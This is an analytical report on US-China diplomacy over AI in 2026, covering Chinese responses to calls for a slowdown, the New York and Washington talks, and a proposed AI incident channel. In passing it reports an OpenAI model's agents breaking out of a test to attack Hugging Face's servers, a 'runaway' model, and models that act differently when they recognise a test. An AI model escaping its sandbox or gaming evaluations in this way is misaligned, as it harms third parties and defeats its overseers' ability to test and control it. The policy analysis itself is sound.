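Asked about Amodei's essay on Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests and would only disrupt global governance. In SEJ's extract, which is harsher, he accused the American executives of spreading "threat narratives".

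Guo was hostile to the proposal, but in these remarks he did not say that China would refuse to slow down whatever the conditions. He did not say what Beijing would do if, for example, Washington offered to slow down too and lifted its chip controls. Headlines about a refusal reasonably describe his tone and China's policy of putting innovation first, but they go slightly beyond what he said.

Stan also reports that the Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". This claim needs more caution because Stan took the quotation from the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, and the newspaper's longer report two days later quotes only the Foreign Ministry. If the Commerce Ministry did say this, it went further than Guo by treating one executive's essay as evidence of US policy.

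### What state media and Chinese experts said

The Global Times gave much fuller reasons. It can print what diplomats would rather not say, but its experts' statements do not commit the government to anything.

Some of them pointed to Amodei's interests. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This is the strongest Chinese objection, because Amodei's own text supports it. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robots in Shenzhen, said that when people claim AI will settle the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

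Others thought the American debate was a sham. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes experts who believed executives and politicians shared the aim of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved, and none of them would really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

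Amodei, Trump and Johnson all wanted to stay ahead of China, as the experts said, but they had a real disagreement, with a lot of money at stake, about whether American companies should slow down. Ma's claim about the companies was also too sweeping, since OpenAI had announced the month before that it would slow part of its work on Astra. The risk is not just an American claim, because China's own security ministry had warned its citizens about a runaway OpenAI model in August.

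Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as evidence that the Americans had reason to be nervous. Such a small gap makes the experts' suspicion more plausible, but it also weakens one of their arguments, because China would stay very close behind if both countries slowed down equally. China would lose mainly if it had expected to overtake the US, or if the chip controls continued to hurt it during the slowdown.

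The research group Omdia also thinks Beijing sees the US calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a short digest of a Guardian article.

Chinese experts were still rejecting a slowdown in December. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. Kanchwala (2026) calls the speakers "leaders" in the headline *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, but they were experts and advisers. Gao is close enough to policy for his view to matter, but he was not announcing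 a decision.

### Can safety keep up without a slowdown?

Read generously, China's position is that safety and development can advance together if everyone follows sensible rules. Wen wants precautions to match the risk, and also told state television that innovation could become destructive without safety. Framework 3.0 takes the same approach. TC260 wants supervised trials that leave developers room to make mistakes, and it wants prompt action against risks to national security or human survival.

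There is good evidence that Beijing means at least some of this. The security review before a public launch already takes up Chinese developers' time. TC260 also describes failures of control in detail and admits that tests may stop being reliable, which would be strange to publish if the only aim were to reassure foreigners.

That admission also exposes the main weakness of the position. Matching precautions to risks works only if someone can measure the risks in time. If a thorough test of a new model took three months and developers finished a better model every two, testers would fall further behind with each release, however good the rules were. They could hire more people or automate the tests, which is roughly what the Chinese approach requires, but if that failed, developers would have to wait.

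Amodei and Gao therefore disagree mostly about whether control can keep up with AI development at its present speed. TC260 seems unsure. The warning about self-improving AI in the framework's preface is very close to Amodei's worry, but TC260 concludes that people should be watchful and doesn't propose slowing down.

### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

A more suspicious reading is that Beijing talks about shared risks to loosen export controls and spread Chinese models. The 2023 initiative, Xi's July speech and Framework 3.0 give this some support, because they all combine calls for human control of AI with complaints about restrictions on technology. In particular, listing the loss of chip supplies as a safety risk lets Beijing present a trade demand as a safety measure.

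Chinese scholars are also fairly open about what the country gains from sharing its models. Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), writing about "sovereign AI" in the Global South, say China combines open source with local deployment and unites developing countries to give them more influence over the rules. For example, a ministry in Jakarta that runs a Chinese model on its own computers gets a cheap system that Washington cannot switch off, while China gets a user and perhaps a vote for its preferred technical standards. Beijing would like other countries to see this as a choice between a Chinese-led path of open source and an American one of export controls, and PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents it that way.

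Self-interest doesn't fully explain China's position. If TC260 wanted only to promote Chinese models, it would hardly have criticised the safeguards of open ones. During the summer, Beijing was also reportedly considering limits on AI exports, which would make Chinese models harder to spread. And poorer countries may benefit from free models and weather warnings even if China provides them for selfish reasons.

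A government can both fear runaway AI and want American chips, so evidence for one motive is not evidence against the other. Concessions that put Beijing at a disadvantage would be more revealing. For example, if it let foreign testers examine an advanced Chinese model before release while the chip controls were still in place, the suspicious reading would be much harder to defend.

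## The US-China AI talks in New York and Washington

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026, four months before Chen's essay, that their governments should hold talks on AI. In September, officials met in New York and the leaders met in Washington. The two governments established a regular dialogue, promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled another round of talks. Neither has explained what would count as an incident or which offices would handle one.

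### From the May summit to the August dialogue

Official contacts on AI go back to November 2023, when Xi met Joe Biden in San Francisco, according to an account from Fudan University. The first government-to-government session followed in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that session as creating a forum for talks. Both sides published summaries but reached no substantive agreement. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

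Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, reporters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about a planned AI dialogue. A spokesperson replied that the two sides were in contact about the visit and that there was nothing specific to release. The Fudan account takes this to mean that AI was a key item for both countries' diplomats. The spokesperson's refusal to answer was weak evidence for that conclusion, although the conclusion turned out to be right.

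Bessent was the first to announce the agreement to hold a dialogue on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed his remarks on 19 May, the week after the summit, and said the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. Xinhua's report on the same briefing, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. Two months later there were still few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

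It was also unclear who would run the talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has described two channels to Washington, one for diplomats and one for the economic and trade teams, and either could have handled the AI talks.

The third session of the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, a semi-official meeting that began in 2023, took place in Beijing on 25 August. "Track 1.5" means that it combines talks between governments (Track 1) with talks between private citizens (Track 2). Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) says the Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments and think tanks. The Americans came from organisations such as the Asia Society, a non-profit based in New York.

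The agenda included AI, political trust and trade. The newspaper published its report on the day of the meeting and gave no results. People at such a meeting can try out ideas that officials would hesitate to raise, but they can't commit either government to anything.

### What Bessent offered before New York

On 16 September, Bessent told Axios that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). He also wanted to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", and expected the talks to cover both open- and closed-weight models. He began by saying that the United States still led in AI, presumably so that nobody at home would see the offer as a retreat.

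The Trump administration had just rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown. Bessent's offer is compatible with that rejection, because a government can warn a rival about accidents without slowing its own development. "Bifurcation" is harder to interpret. It usually means a split of the world's technology into American and Chinese halves, which American chip controls do much to cause. Bessent may have meant something narrower, since in November he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

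Covering both open-weight and closed models gave each side something to complain about, since most of China's leading models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

### The New York session

The two teams met on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had recently promoted to a top trade post, also attended. The talks lasted about eight hours, and Bessent and He spoke alone for part of the day, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA.

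The agenda included AI, tariffs, rare earths and other economic matters, and it is unclear how much of the eight hours was spent on AI. Working-level meetings could continue into Monday. Neither AFP's report nor the Axios preview mentions any other US-China meeting on technology and security that week. Earlier in the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led AI discussions among G20 countries at a meeting in North Carolina.

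Bessent told reporters afterwards that the engagement "on trade and AI" had been very successful. The two sides had discussed setting up a "US-China AI dialogue", and the United States had proposed what he called a "notification mechanism", through which each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to matter for national security. Both sides agreed to meet again. Bessent said officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

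The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. Xinhua described the economic talks in the usual phrases ("candid, in-depth and constructive") and added in one sentence that the teams had also held dialogues on AI-related issues.

On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, described the New York meeting as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under that mechanism. This claim is correct only for the trade channel, because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. Global Times' headline, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), could lead readers to think they had never discussed it before.

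The American and Chinese accounts don't contradict each other, but the American one covers AI in much more detail. He Yadong said the round had produced "multiple points of consensus" on trade, and listed tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier truce. He gave no result for AI and did not mention the notification mechanism. Almost all public information about the AI talks in New York therefore comes from Bessent, who had an interest in calling them a success four days before Xi was due at the White House.

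### Why trade officials handled AI

In 2024 a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese team in Geneva, and the Americans sent people from the White House and the State Department. In 2026 the Treasury took over the subject. A senior American official told Axios this was because Bessent and Greer are "the point guys on China".

Bessent also knew the subject better than most finance ministers. In June, he had stood beside Trump at a G7 press conference where the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards. He had also helped calm relations between the administration and Anthropic after the company fell out with the Pentagon. Axios' sources said the private sector and critical infrastructure operators trusted him.

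The trade channel was practical for both governments. Their trade teams already met regularly and dealt with rare earths, which electronics makers need. A separate AI process would have meant months of argument about who should attend.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. The officials AFP named work on economics and trade, and none of them runs a laboratory or tests models. Because AI is one item in a trade negotiation, either side could cancel the next meeting, including the AI discussion, if the tariff truce collapsed. A negotiator who needs a concession on soybeans might also be tempted to use a safety measure as a bargaining chip.

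It is not clear whether the trade teams will keep handling the AI talks. He Yadong promised to stay in touch with Washington on follow-up work under the trade mechanism. But after Xi's visit, Guo Jiakun, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, called the dialogue "intergovernmental", the word his ministry had used in May. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, expected AI communication to require several departments to coordinate, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). In Beijing, those could include the CAC for rules, the MSS for attacks and the Foreign Ministry for the wording.

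### What Xi's visit added

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

Washington, which had proposed the notification mechanism, got a channel, at least on paper, and China got the regular dialogue between governments that its Foreign Ministry had announced in May. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation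 and competition* (2026).

Each government published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits "related to AI" |
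| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Apart from the names, the two texts are nearly identical, so the negotiators had evidently agreed on the wording. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI because he dislikes the word "artificial". According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing did not use it in the passage it published the next day, and two days later Guo still said "artificial intelligence".

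The difference is mostly cosmetic, but a word with two meanings could cause trouble in an agreement about emergencies. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at nearly everything. The White House plainly doesn't mean this, but under that definition its text would cover only future systems, and a break-in by a model like GPT-5.6 Sol would not be an "SI incident".

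The governments' statements also leave some doubt about the number of rounds so far. Both refer to the "next exchange", which makes New York the first. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu in The Express Tribune, instead says that the first talks are scheduled for November. The count also changes if Geneva is included.

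Some analysts thought the AI channel might prove the most consequential result of the visit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The other results were modest and included Chinese purchases of American coal, joint recommendations for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way, and an extension of the trade truce until 10 January 2027.

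### How an incident channel might work

People have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Leaders could use that line whenever they thought it necessary. A notification mechanism requires more, because a government has to recognise that something has happened, decide that it is serious enough to report, and then tell a rival about it.

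The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how difficult the first step could be. OpenAI's alarm went off only after Hugging Face had shut out OpenAI's agents. If the agents had instead entered the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu, the US government would at first have had nothing to report. The Chinese side would have seen a large automated attack with no explanation, and might reasonably have suspected American intelligence.

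A channel could still have helped if Chinese officials had used it to send technical details of the attack and ask whether Washington recognised them. Washington could then have asked the few American companies with capable enough models to check their test runs. OpenAI might have found the cause sooner, and both governments would have known that the attack was an accident. For this to work, each side needs an office that is open at weekends and has the authority to get quick answers from companies.

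EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The threshold Bessent gave in New York, an incident at "a national security level", leaves each government to decide which incidents qualify.

Both governments would also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning would reveal that a company had lost control of a model and hint at what the model can do. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame a runaway AI. The other side would need evidence such as logs to believe such a claim, and companies and intelligence agencies would be slow to share it.

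Two Chinese scholars raised some of these points before the agreement. Sun wanted the governments to name the responsible departments, specify which incidents require notification and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, wanted clear rules for when the two sides should contact each other. Their suggestions are more specific than anything either government published in September.

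### Did the November round take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

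Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The meeting was friendly, but the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions three days earlier. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and semiconductor controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, he does not describe a session of the AI dialogue or name anyone who attended one, so it is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without publicity, or the governments may have counted the leaders' hour-long meeting as the round. If the two sides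 exchanged testing methods, neither has highlighted it.

The military agreement is worth having, but Bessent described it in two different ways in the same sentence, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked one lorry by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. "Involved" could also mean little more than an officer having ten seconds to approve a list of targets.

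In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would extend that idea to conventional war, where armies already use AI every day. That makes the new agreement more important and much harder for outsiders to check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did Chen's concerns come up?

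Neither Claude Mythos nor GPT-5.5-Cyber, the two models Chen named, appears in the published accounts of the AI discussions in New York, Washington or Shenzhen. But Chow reported in July that the release of Mythos had heightened high-level concern about AI risks in both countries, and Geopolitechs had published an article on whether Mythos was restarting the US-China safety dialogue.

According to The Express Tribune, Bessent thought future discussions could address the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to "non-state actors", such as criminal gangs and terrorists. Chen also believed that AI had made attacks cheaper and easier, so a Chinese official could easily agree to discuss this. But Chen blamed "some countries" as well as organisations, and a discussion about non-state actors would not cover those countries.

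Bessent's other example was "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", or loss of control, which Chen left out of his six risks. On this point, the proposed agenda is closer to Framework 3.0 and the ministry's August notice about GPT-5.6 Sol than to Chen's essay. Loss of control is probably the easiest topic for both sides, because they could discuss it without either admitting to being a threat.

By November Bessent was warning the public about hacking with Chinese AI, as Chen had about American AI. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

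Export controls are harder to trace in the talks. In a July video call, He Lifeng had raised concerns with Bessent about recent US trade curbs, according to a headline in Global Times. The Commerce Ministry's list for September does not mention chips, but it includes the extension of the "Kuala Lumpur" arrangement, the late-2025 truce under which both governments had suspended some export restrictions and tariffs. The New York talks therefore covered part of Chen's complaint about technology controls, but as a trade issue rather than in the AI dialogue.

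Chinese negotiators got no visible relief on the most advanced chips. The November restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said after the summit that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy with a licence. He added that there had been few Chinese orders for it because China was trying to build its own. If that is right, the controls may have become less useful in negotiations, although Chen and other officials continue to object to them.

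### Are the talks worth having?

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued at an Asia Society event in July that talks serve American interests. She said Americans learn from them where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Without talks, she said, Americans would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to say as little as possible. Chinese negotiators can also use the talks to learn about American weaknesses.

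Zhou's argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on either side gaining an advantage. He thinks people understand the benefits of AI much better than its possible harms, and that this uncertainty adds to their fears. Talks can reduce fear that comes from ignorance, but they will do less about well-founded fears, such as Chen's worry that a foreign government might use AI to find flaws in Chinese networks.

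In October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also made a technical case for talks, telling an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that exchanges between specialists could improve safety without binding limits on either side. His examples were methods for assessing loss of control, testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes that contain them. TC260 describes the same problems in Framework 3.0, so Chinese and American testers would have plenty to discuss.

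One objection is that sharing test methods can give away secrets. An American company that explains how it tests a model for hacking skills may reveal which skills it has found. But the design of a sandbox reveals much less than the results of a test, and a stronger sandbox in Shanghai would protect computers in California too. Governments could start by sharing sandbox designs and leave the more sensitive test results for later.

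James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was more doubtful. He said arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and nobody has the data that such negotiations require. This is a good argument against any early treaty to limit AI models, which are much easier to copy and hide than missiles, but a weaker one against the September agreement, which sets no limits. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines would be a more realistic subject for negotiation.

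Sceptics can also point out that the Geneva session produced nothing concrete and that the governments took more than two years to hold another. But in May 2024 the danger of a model breaking out of a test and attacking another company was hypothetical, and by September 2026 both governments had a real case to discuss. The nuclear agreement also came six months after Geneva, although it is uncertain how much the Geneva talks contributed to it.

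Competition is a more serious obstacle. Within one week in November, Washington tightened chip controls, Trump rejected global AI rules, and Bessent called Chinese models dangerous. Sun responds by treating chips, computing power, models and export controls as part of the rivalry, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared risks. Bessent similarly said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

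The separation works well for runaway agents, which neither government wants, but badly for hacking tools. A model like Mythos is a risk to both countries if a criminal gang gets hold of it, but it gives an American intelligence agency an advantage that the agency would not want to discuss with Beijing. The two governments can therefore discuss the part of Chen's warning about gangs, but will probably avoid the part about states.

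Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed a modest start, which he called "selective sharing". The governments would first discuss limited information about particular incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. The Hugging Face case would suit this approach because OpenAI and outside researchers have published so much about it. Even when discussing public reports, officials would learn which facts worried the other side and whom to call next time. Chan also thought that approval from the top mattered in China, where officials need a "green light" before they can engage.

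Sheehan wanted the November meeting to produce a structured, continuing dialogue. He thought a way to communicate about fast-moving, cross-border incidents would also be worthwhile. Chan considered both feasible. The two governments could easily test the communication method by sending each other a practice alert and timing the reply.
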